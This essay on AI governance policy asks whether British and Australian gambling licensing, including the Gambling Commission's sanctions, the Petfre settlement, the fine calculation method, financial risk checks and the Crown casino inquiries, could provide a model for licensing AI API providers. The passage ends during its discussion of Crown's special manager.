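# Gambling licences as a model for holding AI providers accountable

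## How a licence gives a regulator leverage

A gambling licence is a public authority's permission to run a gambling business, such as a casino, betting shop or online betting site. The holder may trade only while it keeps the licence, and it must follow the licence conditions. If it breaks them, the regulator can fine it or suspend or revoke the licence. Whether the same arrangement could work for companies that sell access to AI models depends on where a gambling regulator's power comes from and whether AI companies are in a similar position.

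Great Britain has one of the more elaborate systems. Its regulator, the Gambling Commission, issues operating licences to businesses and personal licences to people in key posts, such as the chief executive and the head of compliance. Local authorities license the premises. An applicant for an operating licence must name everyone who holds 3% or more of the business, according to the gambling lawyers Alaeddini and Whyte in *Gambling Law* (2025). The Commission then examines the applicant's identity and ownership, finances, integrity, competence and any criminal record to judge whether the company and the people behind it are fit to hold a licence. Regulators call this fitness suitability. The holder of an operating licence pays an annual fee and keeps the licence until it gives it up or the Commission revokes it.

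### Screening before trading

Under an ordinary law anyone may open a business, and the state has to find and prove a breach afterwards. Under a licensing system, a company must satisfy the regulator before it serves any customers.

When Nevada legalised casinos in 1931, local police issued licences and collected fees but did not check anyone's background (Roberts, Abarbanel and Bernhard, 2017, *Practical Perspectives on Gambling Regulatory Processes for Study by Japan*). Organised crime moved in and skimmed as much as $7 million a year from one casino. In 1950, US Senate hearings under Estes Kefauver concluded that the licensing system was failing to keep organised crime out, and Nevada faced the threat of a ruinous federal tax on bets. In 1955 the state set up the Gaming Control Board to investigate applicants, and the legislature declared gambling a "revocable privilege". Two years later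 the Nevada Supreme Court held that courts should not re-examine the regulator's expert judgment of suitability. Even in the loose early years, some operators with criminal ties kept to the rules because they did not want to be shut out of the industry.

The usual argument for screening applicants, which the gaming lawyer Anthony Cabot makes in *Licensing*, is that it is most useful where customers have to trust the operator and violations are hard to spot. In such cases, keeping dishonest people out is easier than catching them. In one online poker scandal, for example, people connected with a site's former owner could see other players' cards, and players lost millions of dollars.

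But Cabot does not think licensing is always the better tool. Regulators screen applicants to predict their behaviour, whereas rules and enforcement control it. A regulator worried about players' deposits can investigate whether an applicant is likely to steal them or require the company to place the money with a trusted third party, and Cabot prefers the second where it works. Screening also costs money. One new casino jurisdiction required a licence of anyone who made gambling chips, but the licence cost more than any chip contract was worth, and no manufacturer applied.

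It is hard to tell how many unfit applicants screening keeps out. The Gambling Commission's *Annex A*, the data appendix to its annual report, shows that it granted 4,262 applications in 2024–25 and refused 46. Most of its decisions concerned personal licences, and only 143 were about new operating licences. The refusal rate of about 1% could mean that the check is easy to pass, or that unfit applicants stay away or drop out when the questions start (122 applications were withdrawn).

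What happens after a regulator grants a licence matters at least as much as the decision to grant it. Licence conditions commonly require customer due diligence, which means checking, at sign-up and afterwards, who customers are, where their money comes from and what they do with the service. The identity check is often called "know your customer", or KYC.

### The ladder of sanctions

When the Commission reviews a licence it can drop the matter, or it can choose from a ladder of responses. Advice is the informal bottom rung, and the *Gambling Act 2005* provides the rest. The Gambling Commission's *Indicative sanctions* sets out when each one fits:

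1. Advice suits minor, isolated breaches that the company shows it will fix. The Commission keeps a record and may bring it up later.
2. A warning suits a failing that did not seriously affect consumers and is unlikely to recur. The Commission usually publishes it. A similar breach later counts as significantly worse, and a second warning is highly unlikely.
3. An added or amended condition lets the company go on trading under tighter terms, where the fault is specific and the company can correct it.
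4. A fine should remove any gain from the breach and deter other companies. Britain scales its fines to gross gambling yield, the stakes a company takes minus the prizes it pays.
5. Suspension stops the licensed activity temporarily. It suits serious failings by a company that the Commission still thinks could be fit. The Commission can also suspend a licence while a review is under way, before it has reached any findings.
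6. Revocation ends the permission. The Commission reserves it for companies it judges unsuitable, for instance after persistent dishonesty, and tells its decision makers not to revoke merely because the public wants someone to blame.

The Commission can impose a severe sanction without trying milder ones first, and it can combine sanctions. In May 2025 it fined the betting company Spreadex £2,022,000 and gave it a warning in the same case, as the law firm CMS reports in *Gambling operators hit by flurry of Gambling Commission regulatory action*.

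The Commission's heavier sanctions have wider grounds than its fines, which matters a good deal for leverage. It can fine a company only for breaching a licence condition, but it can suspend or revoke a licence because it finds the company unsuitable or because the company failed to cooperate with a review.

Spribe, an Estonian company that makes online casino games, had a licence to supply software but had been running games for its customers from its own servers, which requires a separate "host" licence. The Commission suspended its software licence in October 2025, on grounds of suitability, and lifted the suspension five months later. In June 2026 it closed the review with a warning. It imposed no fine, and CMS suggests in *Gambling Commission targets software suppliers and operators in latest enforcement round* that this may be because Spribe traded outside its licence without breaching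 a condition of it. The Commission could have prosecuted, since providing gambling facilities without the right licence can be a crime, but it would have had to prove an offence in court, whereas it could suspend the licence without a trial.

Suspensions are fairly rare, though, and most of the Commission's work involves milder measures. In 2024–25 it took nearly 9,700 compliance actions, compared with 24 enforcement cases that led to £4.2 million in penalties, according to the trade publication SBC News (2026).

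That shape fits the enforcement pyramid in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a standard work on how regulators secure compliance. The pyramid has persuasion at its wide base and loss of the licence at its tip. They argue that the middle layers make enforcement credible. If a regulator's only power is to take a television station off the air, the threat is empty for a small offence, because the public would not accept it and the station knows that. A regulator with several intermediate penalties can answer each refusal to cooperate with a slightly heavier one, so a company gains nothing by stalling. The possibility of losing the licence still matters because it gives companies a reason to respond to persuasion.

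Some of their evidence comes from a classification of 96 Australian agencies. One cluster, the "benign big guns", had enormous powers, such as closing a business by revoking its licence, but never or hardly ever used them. That fits the theory, but it would also fit a group of timid agencies. The British figures are ambiguous in the same way. The Commission called a fall in penalties from £7.2 million the year before "potentially positive", a possible sign of better compliance, but less enforcement would also reduce penalties.

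### When compliance pays

The arithmetic of deterrence goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Offending should then fall if punishment becomes either likelier or heavier. A licence adds the possible loss of the whole business to the ordinary risk of a fine. The inequality below puts the two together. It is an illustration made for this comparison, with invented numbers, and no regulator uses it. A licensed company complies when

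C < pF + r(V − V0)

where

- C is what the company saves by breaking the rule, for instance by skipping checks on its customers;
- p is the chance of a fine and F is its size;
- r is the chance of losing the licence;
- V is the value of the licensed business, and V0 is its value if the owners ran it without that licence.

Take C = £5 million, p = 0.3, F = £5 million, r = 0.05 and V = £200 million. The expected fine is £1.5 million, far less than the £5 million saving. A regulator that could only impose fines would have to charge more than £16.7 million for the expected fine to exceed that saving.

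If the business is worthless without its licence, then V0 = 0 and the expected loss from revocation is 5% of £200 million, or £10 million. The right side comes to £11.5 million and the company complies. If the owners could instead move to an unlicensed website and keep £150 million of the value, losing the licence would cost them only £50 million. The expected loss would shrink to £2.5 million and the right side would fall to £4 million, so the company would break the rule even though the fine and the chances of punishment had not changed. It breaks the rule whenever V0 is above £130 million.

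Licence leverage is a regulator's power to change a company's conduct because the company needs the regulator's permission to keep trading. It is represented by r(V − V0), where r is the company's perceived chance of losing its licence and V − V0 is the value it would lose with it. Leverage can fail if either is too small. Ayres and Braithwaite's point about empty threats concerns r. In this example, even if the company would be left with nothing (V0 = 0), it stops complying if it thinks its chance of losing the licence is below 1.75%.

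Banking provides some evidence on the other part, V − V0. In *Banks with Something to Lose*, Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996) studied more than 100 US bank holding companies between 1986 and 1994. Those with more "franchise value", meaning expected future profits, had steadier share returns, held more capital and spread their loans more widely. These owners feared insolvency more than revocation, so the study supports only the general idea that people with more to lose take fewer chances. Part of the banks' franchise value had come from rules that limited competition. Cabot counts the same effect as a drawback of gambling licences, because players get a worse price when few companies compete. A regulator that opens its market to everyone may therefore lose some of its leverage.

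The inequality also oversimplifies by treating a 5% chance of losing £200 million as equivalent to a certain loss of £10 million. Becker reports a common view among judges that offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, which in his theory means that they like risk. A company that liked risk would be less deterred by a small chance of revocation than the inequality implies, though the estimates Becker cites come from felonies and are a weak guide to how company boards behave. The inequality also ignores disagreements within a company. Braithwaite met coal-mine safety directors who privately urged inspectors to insist on repairs that head office had refused to pay for.

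Even as a crude model, it needs three things to be true of the world.

Licensing requires an identifiable operator, because a regulator cannot judge the suitability of someone it cannot find. Cabot notes that online gambling has a history of owners who hide behind brands or proxies.

A regulator's order to stop a service works only if the operator is able to stop it. Stakelogic, which supplies games to the British market, controlled its games and disabled all of them there after it learned how many ran faster than the rules allow.

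The licence must also be worth more than the alternative. This depends partly on the state, which can push V0 down. In Britain, running a gambling company without a licence is a crime, and unlicensed companies may not advertise. In 2023 the government also proposed letting the Commission require internet and payment companies to block illegal sites. These companies are points of control, because the activity must pass through them and a regulator can act on them even when the operator is out of reach.

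### API providers and open-weight models

An API provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs an AI model on its own or rented computers and sells access to it over the internet. The customer's software sends requests and gets answers back through an application programming interface (API). Because the customer never holds the model, the provider can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 on the US government's orders. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable computers can then download and run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

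The gambling comparison is attractive because an API provider looks a lot like an online casino. Both are identifiable companies with owners, deal with customers continuously through accounts, and can switch the service off. It is less obvious that a licence would be worth more to an API provider than operating without one, since that depends on which countries require a licence and where else the provider could sell.

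Gambling-style licensing fits open-weight models poorly. British gambling law does cover companies that supply software without hosting it, but the businesses that use that software to offer games to British players need their own licences, whereas anyone can download published weights.

The comparison has a weakness even for API providers, because gambling mostly harms the customer and the people around them, while much AI misuse harms strangers. Cabot's reasons for licensing reflect this focus on the customer, as they are largely about protecting players from cheating, unfair games and unpaid winnings, along with protecting the government's revenue. A cheated gambler has an account, a record of bets and a motive to complain. If a customer uses a model to write fraudulent emails, the customer is satisfied, the provider gets paid, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved.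 Fewer complaints mean a lower chance of detection, so p and r are both likely to be smaller.

Money laundering is the closest gambling comes to this problem. When a thief bets with stolen money, the victim is not the casino's customer, and the casino may profit. Regulators respond by requiring operators to ask where the money came from. An AI provider can copy casinos' identity checks, but it is harder to establish what a customer intends to do with the answers, which a bank statement does not show.

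## Betfred: licence conditions and fines in Great Britain

Betfred is a British bookmaker with betting shops and a website, which is run by a separate company, Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited. In June 2026, Petfre agreed to pay £900,000 because it had been too slow to notice and help customers who showed signs of harm. The Gambling Commission only had to show that Petfre had broken a condition of its licence, not that it had cheated anyone.

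The Betfred case is fairly ordinary, and the documents let us follow one licence condition from the rulebook to the payment. A regulator might want a similar condition for API providers, since it requires a company to watch how customers use its service and to step in when something looks wrong.

### How a code of practice becomes a condition

The *Gambling Act 2005* leaves the detailed rules on looking after customers to codes of practice that the Commission issues. Under section 82, every operating licence requires its holder to comply with any relevant part of a code that the Commission has labelled a social responsibility provision. The rest of a code does not bind companies automatically, as the Act's explanatory notes point out, but the Commission can attach other parts to a licence as ordinary conditions.

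The Commission can change the rules quickly, because one new social responsibility provision binds every company it covers without a new Act or an amendment to each licence. Section 82 also makes a licensed company answerable for the people it employs or engages to do operational work.

Petfre broke provision 3.4.3, set out in the Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction*. The provision applies to most companies that offer gambling at a distance, mainly online. The Commission uses "customer interaction" to mean how a company notices that a customer may be coming to harm and what it does next. The provision's fourteen paragraphs are built around three duties.

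The first is to identify harm. A company must monitor each account from the day it opens, using at least seven kinds of indicator:

- how much the customer spends
- patterns in that spending
- time spent gambling
- gambling behaviour, such as chasing losses
- what the customer tells staff
- use of tools such as deposit limits
- signs in the account itself, such as failed deposits

The second duty is to act in proportion to the signs. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) sets out a scale of responses, from pop-up messages through phone calls and a compulsory spending limit to closing the account. When the signs are already strong, a company must not work its way up the scale, and it must stop marketing to the customer and offering new bonuses. Paragraph 11 also requires automated processes that act on strong signs in good time. Staff must review each automated decision,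 and the customer can contest it.

The company's third duty is to evaluate whether its interventions change what customers do and whether it is contacting at least as many people as it would expect from published rates of problem gambling.

Most of this describes a result and leaves the method to the company. The company even defines, in its own procedures, the "strong indicators of harm" that trigger automatic action. That makes sense where the company knows its products and customers far better than the regulator does, but it also lets a company set its thresholds too high. According to the guidance, many companies have relied on deposit or loss thresholds far above what most people can spend on leisure.

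Most of the provision took effect in September 2022, but the duty to take the guidance into account did not apply until 31 October 2023, partly because the industry had asked for more time, as the law firm Harris Hagan reports in *New remote customer interaction requirements take effect…in part*. The Commission dates Petfre's breaches from that day.

### The review of Petfre

Operating licences do not expire, so the Gambling Commission re-examines companies through routine compliance assessments and licence reviews. Section 116 of the *Gambling Act 2005* allows it to review a licence when it has reason to suspect a breach of a condition. A senior manager can open a review, according to the Commission's *Corporate Governance Framework*. The Commission must tell the company about the review, explain the procedure and let it make its case.

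Gambling Commission staff assessed Petfre's online business in May and June 2024, and a section 116 review followed. The Commission's *Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026) sets out the findings.

Once Petfre's safer gambling process had flagged an account for review, it would not flag that account again for seven days, whatever the customer did. When one customer passed a deposit trigger, Petfre contacted them and decided to do nothing more. Within the next 24 hours the customer deposited and lost a further £17,900, and nobody intervened.

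The company also had no automated process for customers who showed strong signs of harm, and it had never clearly defined which signs were strong enough to trigger one.

According to the Commission, Petfre broke paragraphs 1, 2, 4 and 7 of the provision between 31 October 2023 and 24 June 2024. Its breach of paragraph 11, on automation, lasted until December 2025, about eighteen months after the assessment. The Commission still gave Petfre credit for swiftly drawing up a plan to fix the failings, sending updates and cooperating fully. A swift plan is consistent with the long delay, since automatic interventions probably take longer to build and test than a seven-day gap takes to close. But Petfre kept taking bets throughout, and for those eighteen months its customers lacked a protection that the licence required.

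The company's record counted against it. In October 2025, for example, it had agreed to pay £240,000 over slot games that failed to show players how much they had won or lost overall, or celebrated some payouts no bigger than the stake as wins, as CMS describes. Petfre had reported that fault itself and withdrawn the games. The statements the Commission had already published about similar failings at other companies also counted against Petfre. A public statement about one company therefore makes it harder for competitors that later make the same mistake to plead ignorance.

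The case ended in a regulatory settlement. Petfre paid £900,000 "in lieu of a financial penalty", contributed to the cost of the investigation and accepted publication of the facts. The money went to the Consolidated Fund, the government's general account. Settlements allow more flexibility than fines over where the money goes. In 2025, for example, the online casino NetBet paid its £650,000 settlement to socially responsible causes.

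The settlement came two years after the assessment. The Commission plans to consult on replacing its Regulatory Panels and Director's hearings with a single review stage, but it has given no date or details, according to *Gambling Commission Plans Single-Stage Review Consultation* (Tupikova, 2026).

### How the Commission calculates a fine

The Petfre statement includes no seriousness rating or revenue figure, so an outsider cannot work out how the Commission arrived at £900,000. The general method is public, however, because the Gambling Commission's *Statement of principles for determining financial penalties* (2017) has contained a seven-step calculation since October 2025. The same principles apply to settlement payments.

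1. Work out what the company gained from the breach, or what its customers lost, if anyone can establish the figure with reasonable accuracy. The Commission calls this sum the disgorgement element and sets it aside until step 5.
2. Rate the seriousness of the breach from 1 to 5, and take a percentage of the company's GGY for the period of the breach. This is the starting point for the penal element, the part of the fine meant to punish and deter.
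3. Raise or lower the penal element for aggravating and mitigating factors.
4. Raise it again if it would be too small to deter this company or others.
5. Take off 5% to 30% if the company admitted the breach and settled early, then add the disgorgement element.
6. Reduce the total if paying it would threaten the company's solvency or its ability to go on trading. The Commission can look at the resources of the parent company and the ultimate owner before it agrees.
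7. Check that the result is proportionate.

The percentages for step 2 are:

| Seriousness level | Share of GGY during the breach |
|---|---|
| 1 (least serious) | Under 1% |
| 2 | From 1% to just under 3% |
| 3 | From 3% to just under 5% |
| 4 | From 5% to just under 10% |
| 5 (most serious) | 10% to 15%, or more in exceptional circumstances |

The starting point is based only on GGY earned under the licence in question, so it excludes a company's revenue in other countries. The Commission may drop the percentage where it would make little sense. The Gambling Commission's *2023 Consultation on proposed changes related to financial penalties* gives the examples of failings at one betting shop in a large chain, and of white label operators, which run a service under another company's brand and do not depend on GGY for their income.

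Suppose a company had GGY of £100 million during a breach, and the Commission rates the breach at level 3 and chooses 4%. All the figures in this example are invented, including the sizes of the adjustments. The Commission publishes the range of the discount but no scale for the other adjustments.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gain from the breach, set aside | £0.6m |
| 2 | 4% of £100m | £4.0m |
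| 3 | Add 10% for a poor record | £4.4m |
| 4 | Add 25% for deterrence | £5.5m |
| 5 | Take off 20% for early settlement | £4.4m |
| 5 | Add back the gain of £0.6m | £5.0m |
| 6 and 7 | No change | £5.0m |

If the company had fought the case and lost, it would have paid £6.1 million, so settling early saved it £1.1 million. The discount does not apply to the £0.6 million, so a company cannot keep part of what it gained by settling.

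The formula also gives a company a reason to end a breach quickly. If the £100 million came in over ten months, each extra month would add about £400,000 to the starting point for the fine.

Its weak spot is step 1. Wiggin, a law firm that advises gambling companies, says in *As the Commission aims for “clarity and transparency”* that the gain is often impossible to calculate. The Commission looks at a sample of customer accounts, and nobody can reliably scale up the failings it finds there to the whole customer base. Wiggin expects that most cases will have no disgorgement element and that the penalty will have to depend on the seriousness rating.

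Suppose that lax checks brought in 6% of the company's GGY, or £6 million, from customers it should have stopped. Without disgorgement, the fine in the example is £4.4 million, so the company would keep £1.6 million before tax and costs even if the Commission caught it every time. The 6% is a guess, but a plausible one, because the Commission accepts that a small group of high-spending customers supplies a significant proportion of GGY.

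The Commission does not catch every breach. It says that a fine should make breaking the rules cost more than following them, but none of the seven steps explicitly accounts for the chance of detection. In the earlier illustration, only a fine of more than £16.7 million would have deterred the company by itself. For a company with GGY of £100 million, the normal maximum for the worst breaches is £15 million before adjustments. The percentages alone would therefore not be enough, though the deterrence uplift or the possibility of losing the licence could make up the difference.

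Wiggin also objects that the seriousness rating includes whether a company acted deliberately or tried to hide a breach. It says this looks more like an aggravating factor, and the Commission might count it twice. Its other complaints are that nobody knows how large the deterrence uplift will be, and that Step 7 was not in the proposals the Commission consulted on and could raise a fine as well as lower it.

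These are fair points about consistency, but a company that could predict its fine exactly could also treat it as a fee. The Commission's Petfre statement gives neither the seriousness level nor the percentage of gross gambling yield (GGY). Publishing both once a case is over could answer much of the criticism, because they would no longer help that company plan its breach.

### A second layer of checks

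Code provision 3.4.3 requires a company to look for signs of harm in what customers do on its own site. But if a customer loses £6,000 in a day, the betting record will not show whether that person is wealthy or already behind on the mortgage. The Commission therefore decided in July 2026 to introduce financial risk assessments.

When a customer's net deposits pass a threshold, the gambling company will ask a credit reference agency for a report on whether the customer is in financial difficulty. The company will receive an overall rating and information on defaults, multiple arrears, significant arrears and any debt management plan. The assessment does not affect the customer's credit score. Rhodes (2026), who runs the project at the Commission, insists in *Financial risk assessments pilot* that it is not an "affordability check", because it does not look at income or try to estimate how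 much anyone can afford to lose. Customers can keep gambling during the assessment.

Companies already run a lighter financial vulnerability check, which uses only public records such as bankruptcy orders. The new assessments draw on credit data that gambling companies could not previously see, and they apply only to high spenders. The thresholds come from the Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026):

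| Stage | Customers aged 25 or over | Higher-risk groups, such as under-25s |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, largest companies only | Over £5,000 in 24 hours | Over £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Interim stages | Not yet set | Not yet set |
| Final stage | Over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | Over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

The Petfre customer who deposited and lost £17,900 in a day would have exceeded the first-stage threshold. A customer of Platinum Gaming, which runs the British Unibet site, lost more than £31,000 over nine months without the company making contact. That customer might never have deposited £5,000 in one day, and so might have gone unchecked until the final stage. In either case, the assessment would have told the company only about debts. Someone with a good credit record could lose all their savings without the assessment flagging it, so the company would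 still have to rely on the indicators in 3.4.3.

#### What the pilot measured

The Commission tested financial risk checks from September 2024 with a group of the largest online companies. The pilot's second stage covered 860,000 accounts and about 1.7 million checks, according to InterGame's *Gambling Commission claims more financial risk check success*. The agencies could assess about 97% of the customers without asking them for anything, compared with the 80% the government had expected.

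Fewer than 3% of active accounts would need an assessment once the final thresholds apply. If the agencies cannot match 3% of those, about one active account in 1,000 would need an assessment but be unable to get one automatically. The government originally estimated about six in 1,000.

Some of the failed matches were the companies' fault, because they had let customers register with an initial instead of a first name, or with a business address. Companies already have to verify their customers' identities, so the pilot found possible breaches of that rule involving customers who were spending heavily.

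The pilot also supported the case for looking at customers' debts. High spenders were two to four times as likely as comparable consumers to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted in the previous twelve months. These figures do not show that gambling caused the debts, but the companies were not identifying or supporting all of these customers.

The results on using the reports were less clear. Harris Hagan notes that a "green" rating meant different things at different credit agencies, and that companies were unsure what response would be proportionate. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, replies that when agencies disagree, the most likely reasons are that one has underestimated the customer's difficulties or has updated its records at a different time. She adds that companies' current methods are far more inconsistent.

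The scheme is still not running. In November 2026 the Commission named the groups that will work on it and said it would confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*).

#### Privacy and displacement

One objection is that gambling companies should not see people's credit records. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, concluded in 2023 that the law does not prevent these checks if companies and lenders share the data transparently and proportionately. The credit industry then made a specific exemption from its own data-sharing rules. The Gambling Commission says companies will be able to use the information only for regulatory purposes, never commercial ones, and that it has strong powers against any company that breaks this rule.

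The Commission has those powers, but it would have to discover misuse before it could use them. Misuse inside a company's marketing department would be harder to spot than a missing check, and the pilot had just found companies falling short on something as basic as customers' names.

The other objection is that customers will leave for illegal sites that make no checks. *Data inconsistences and 'self-harm on an immense scale'* (Evans, 2026) reported the industry's reaction to the July decision. *Financial risk assessments in a changed world* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) had already argued for a pause, because companies were facing higher taxes, more compliance work and a growing black market all at once.

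The Commission has several answers to the concern that the assessments drive customers to illegal sites. Rhodes points out that press reports of this already happening could not have been right, since no company had yet acted on an assessment. Companies say that customers leave when asked for bank statements, and the assessments should mean fewer such requests. Customers are also less likely to leave if a company responds proportionately, for instance by sending less marketing or helping them set a deposit limit, than if it closes their account.

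The second answer is persuasive for the great majority of high spenders, who would pass the check without noticing it. It does not help with the customers the policy is meant for, who will notice because the company is supposed to act on the result. Companies took no action on the results during the pilot, so it cannot show how many of these customers would leave. The Commission's prediction and the industry's both remain untested.

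The Commission has dealt with the uncertainty partly by deciding not to punish companies, in the early stages, for failing to act on a worrying assessment. That gives companies less reason to close accounts in a panic, but it also means that for a while they will have to request assessments they can largely ignore. Because 3.4.3 still applies, the Commission can still fine a company that ignores other signs of harm in the same customer.

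### Changes in conduct and changes in harm

Reasonable evidence suggests that licence conditions change what companies do, at least after the Commission has caught them. Petfre drew up a plan and reported on its progress. Between May and December 2025 the Commission took action against thirteen companies. Ten paid fines or settlements, and the Commission suspended the licences of the other three. It also required several of the companies that paid, including Spreadex and Platinum Gaming, to hire outside auditors to check that the changes had taken effect.

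It is less clear how well companies behave when they have not been caught breaking the rules. The best snapshot is in the Gambling Commission's *Annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025*, which gives the results of its full initial assessments. The Commission rated 73% of companies good or satisfactory on consumer protection and found significant failings at 19.72%. It found significant failings on crime prevention at 18.31% of companies, and on whether gambling was fair and open at 4.22%.

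The percentages fit a sample of 71 companies, 14 of which had significant failings on consumer protection. The sample is small, and if the Commission picks companies it is already concerned about, the figure overstates the problem across the industry. The results also can't be compared with the previous year's, because the Commission used different categories then.

The Commission has also found failings at some companies more than once. ProgressPlay paid about £170,000 in 2022 and £1 million in 2025 for similar failings. Platinum Gaming paid £2.9 million in 2023 and £10 million in 2025, although the second case covered breaches from January 2023 onwards, some of which may have happened before the first fine. Done Brothers, which runs Betfred's shops, settled for £3.25 million in 2023, and the Commission then found new failings from 2024 and 2025, most of them technical. These cases show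 that a fine does not reliably prevent further failings. They don't show how often fines work, because they leave out companies that improved after being fined or after seeing another company fined.

The Commission published fuller guidance on customer interaction in 2018, strengthened the requirements in 2019 and replaced them for online companies with provision 3.4.3 in 2022. These repeated changes also suggest that companies were not behaving as the Commission wanted.

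There is much less evidence about harm to gamblers. The third annual report from Britain's large official gambling survey came out in July 2026, along with the survey's first three-year trends. But a change in the national figures would not by itself show the effect of one licence condition, because taxes, advertising, new products and illegal sites all change at the same time.

The research institute NatCen is evaluating the reforms that followed the government's 2023 review of gambling law. According to a government answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling*, this work covers measures already in force, so it leaves out financial risk assessments. NatCen also evaluated the pilot of these assessments, which tested such things as how many checks could run without documents, how quickly the agencies replied and whether their data were meaningful. The pilot could not have measured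 a change in harm because nothing changed for customers.

Companies should have better evidence, because 3.4.3 requires them to test whether their interventions work and to be able to show the Commission the results. But a company can see only its own customers. If it limits someone's deposits and the person stops playing, it will record a success, even if that person is now losing just as much with a competitor or on an illegal site.

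The staged introduction of risk assessments offers a way round this. The largest companies will start before the rest, and the first threshold will separate customers who deposit just over £5,000 in a day from otherwise similar customers who deposit just under it. Researchers could compare the two groups a year later to see whether they had fallen further into debt, the outcome that matters most for this policy. They would not need to know where anyone had gambled in the meantime, because the credit agencies would already hold the debt records.

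## Crown and Star: casinos found unfit that kept operating

In 2021 and 2022, official inquiries found two of Australia's largest casino companies, Crown Resorts and Star Entertainment, unfit to hold casino licences. Both had let suspected criminals move money through their casinos for years. Crown's Melbourne casino and Star's Sydney casino still stayed open.

A large casino has reason to doubt that it would ever lose its licence, because thousands of jobs and a good deal of tax revenue would be lost too. The Gambling Commission seemed to face no such obstacle when it suspended three small British bookmakers within about a month in 2026.

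### What Crown knew about its customers

Crown's VIP International unit sought wealthy gamblers overseas, especially in China, and had a turnover of A$31 billion in 2011. Many came through junket operators, who arrange gambling trips for high rollers. Junkets make customer due diligence harder because the casino deals largely with the operator, who may know far more than the casino does about where the gamblers' money comes from.

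In 2019 newspapers reported that some of Crown's junket operators had links to organised crime. The New South Wales regulator appointed Patricia Bergin, a former judge, to investigate, and she reported in February 2021. Her main findings appear in the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence's *The Bergin Inquiry*, a chapter of a later report from the state of Victoria:

- Between 2014 and 2019, Crown enabled money laundering through the bank accounts of two subsidiaries, Southbank and Riverbank. It changed nothing when its bankers warned it.
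- Between 2012 and 2020, Crown did business with junket operators who had links to triads (Chinese crime syndicates) and other gangs. It carried on after the press, and its own due diligence reports, had raised those links.
- Between 2014 and 2016, Crown pursued aggressive sales in China despite the danger to its staff there. In October 2016 Chinese police arrested 19 of them, and 16 went to prison.

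Crown later accepted that launderers had apparently used the accounts, but said it had helped them "inadvertently". That is harder to believe of the junkets, because Crown's checks had worked and it kept the customers despite the warning in its own files. A regulator that only asks whether a company has run its checks would have missed this.

Bergin found Crown unfit to run a casino in Sydney, where it had just spent A$2.2 billion on a new complex. The hotel and shops had already opened, but the casino had to stay shut, according to the BBC's *Crown Resorts*.

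Victoria, where Crown had held the Melbourne licence since 1993, set up its own royal commission within weeks. Ray Finkelstein, a former Federal Court judge, led it and reported in October 2021. In the commission's *Overview*, he called Crown Melbourne's conduct "disgraceful". Between 2012 and 2016, Crown had let wealthy Chinese customers transfer up to A$160 million for gambling under the pretence of paying for hotel services. This broke Chinese currency controls and probably allowed money laundering. Crown had also underpaid its casino tax, hidden the reason from the regulator, and given the regulator false information during investigations.

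Victoria had reviewed Crown's suitability regularly. The 2018 review took place amid allegations of money laundering. The regulator was also investigating the China arrests separately, but Crown hindered that investigation, and it was unfinished when the review ended. The Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC), which has since replaced that regulator, describes the episode in its *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024). Finkelstein thought Crown had started to reform only because of the press and the inquiries.

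### Why Crown kept its Melbourne licence

Victorian law let the regulator cancel, suspend or vary the licence, issue a letter of censure, or fine Crown up to A$1 million. Crown had already paid more than A$61.5 million in back taxes and interest, so the largest possible fine would have been trivial.

If the regulator suspended the licence, it could appoint a manager to run the casino in the meantime, but in the royal commission's *The powers of the regulator* (2021), Finkelstein called this arrangement "most likely unworkable". The manager had to run the casino in the manager's own name, which meant taking over contracts with thousands of staff and suppliers. Lenders with claims on the gaming equipment could have seized it, and the manager had no power to sell it to a new operator.

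The remaining option was to cancel the licence. Crown's barrister argued that the company employed more than 12,500 people, had paid at least A$1.4 billion in taxes since 2014 and provided about a tenth of Melbourne's hotel rooms, The Standard reported. Lawyers for Crown's directors also wrote to the responsible minister, without sending the commission a copy, to warn that losing the licence could put Crown in default on its loans and threaten more than 11,000 jobs.

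Finkelstein was scathing about the letter. He wrote that Crown had brought any financial trouble on itself and had presumably made plans with its lenders. A profitable casino would always find a buyer ("Someone will always step in," he told Crown's barrister), and most of the staff would keep their jobs under the new owner.

He nevertheless recommended against immediate cancellation, giving two reasons in the royal commission's *The path to suitability*. The casino would probably close until a replacement took over, which would hurt nearby businesses and an economy already weakened by the pandemic. More important, in his view, Crown could reform. It had replaced directors and senior managers and banned junkets, and he expected the rest of its programme to succeed.

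Xavier Connor, who led an inquiry into casinos for Victoria in 1983, doubted that cancelling a licence would be as effective a sanction as it seemed, because of the effect on jobs and tourism. He thought the law had to include the power anyway.

Finkelstein also drew on an English case from the early 1980s. The authorities had cancelled the licences of three gaming clubs for serious breaches. Before the appeal, the owners sold the companies, and the new owners argued that the clubs now deserved to keep their licences. The Court of Appeal agreed that a court must consider whether a company has changed, but added that the authorities could still cancel the licence to deter others. Otherwise owners could run a club disgracefully, make a lot of money and sell up when caught.

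The first part of that judgment supports Finkelstein's recommendation better than the second does. He thought Crown could become, in substance, a different company if its directors, managers, culture and owners all changed. Its largest shareholder, with 37% of Crown Resorts, was CPH, the private company of the billionaire James Packer. Finkelstein agreed with Bergin that CPH's influence had encouraged Crown to put profit first, and he recommended a law to force its stake below 5%. Yet he also objected to suspending the licence partly because Crown's share price would fall, making it harder for CPH to sell at a reasonable price. The US investment firm Blackstone later bought Crown Resorts in a multi-billion-dollar deal. CPH lost its casinos but could keep the money from the sale, which is close to the outcome the English court had warned about.

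### Two years under a special manager

Finkelstein's alternative was a special manager, an outsider who would oversee the company while it went on running the casino. He expected a suspension to disrupt Crown's reforms and weaken its incentive to finish them. Under his proposal the special manager could:

- attend board and committee meetings, though without a vote
- read all the company's records, including confidential legal advice
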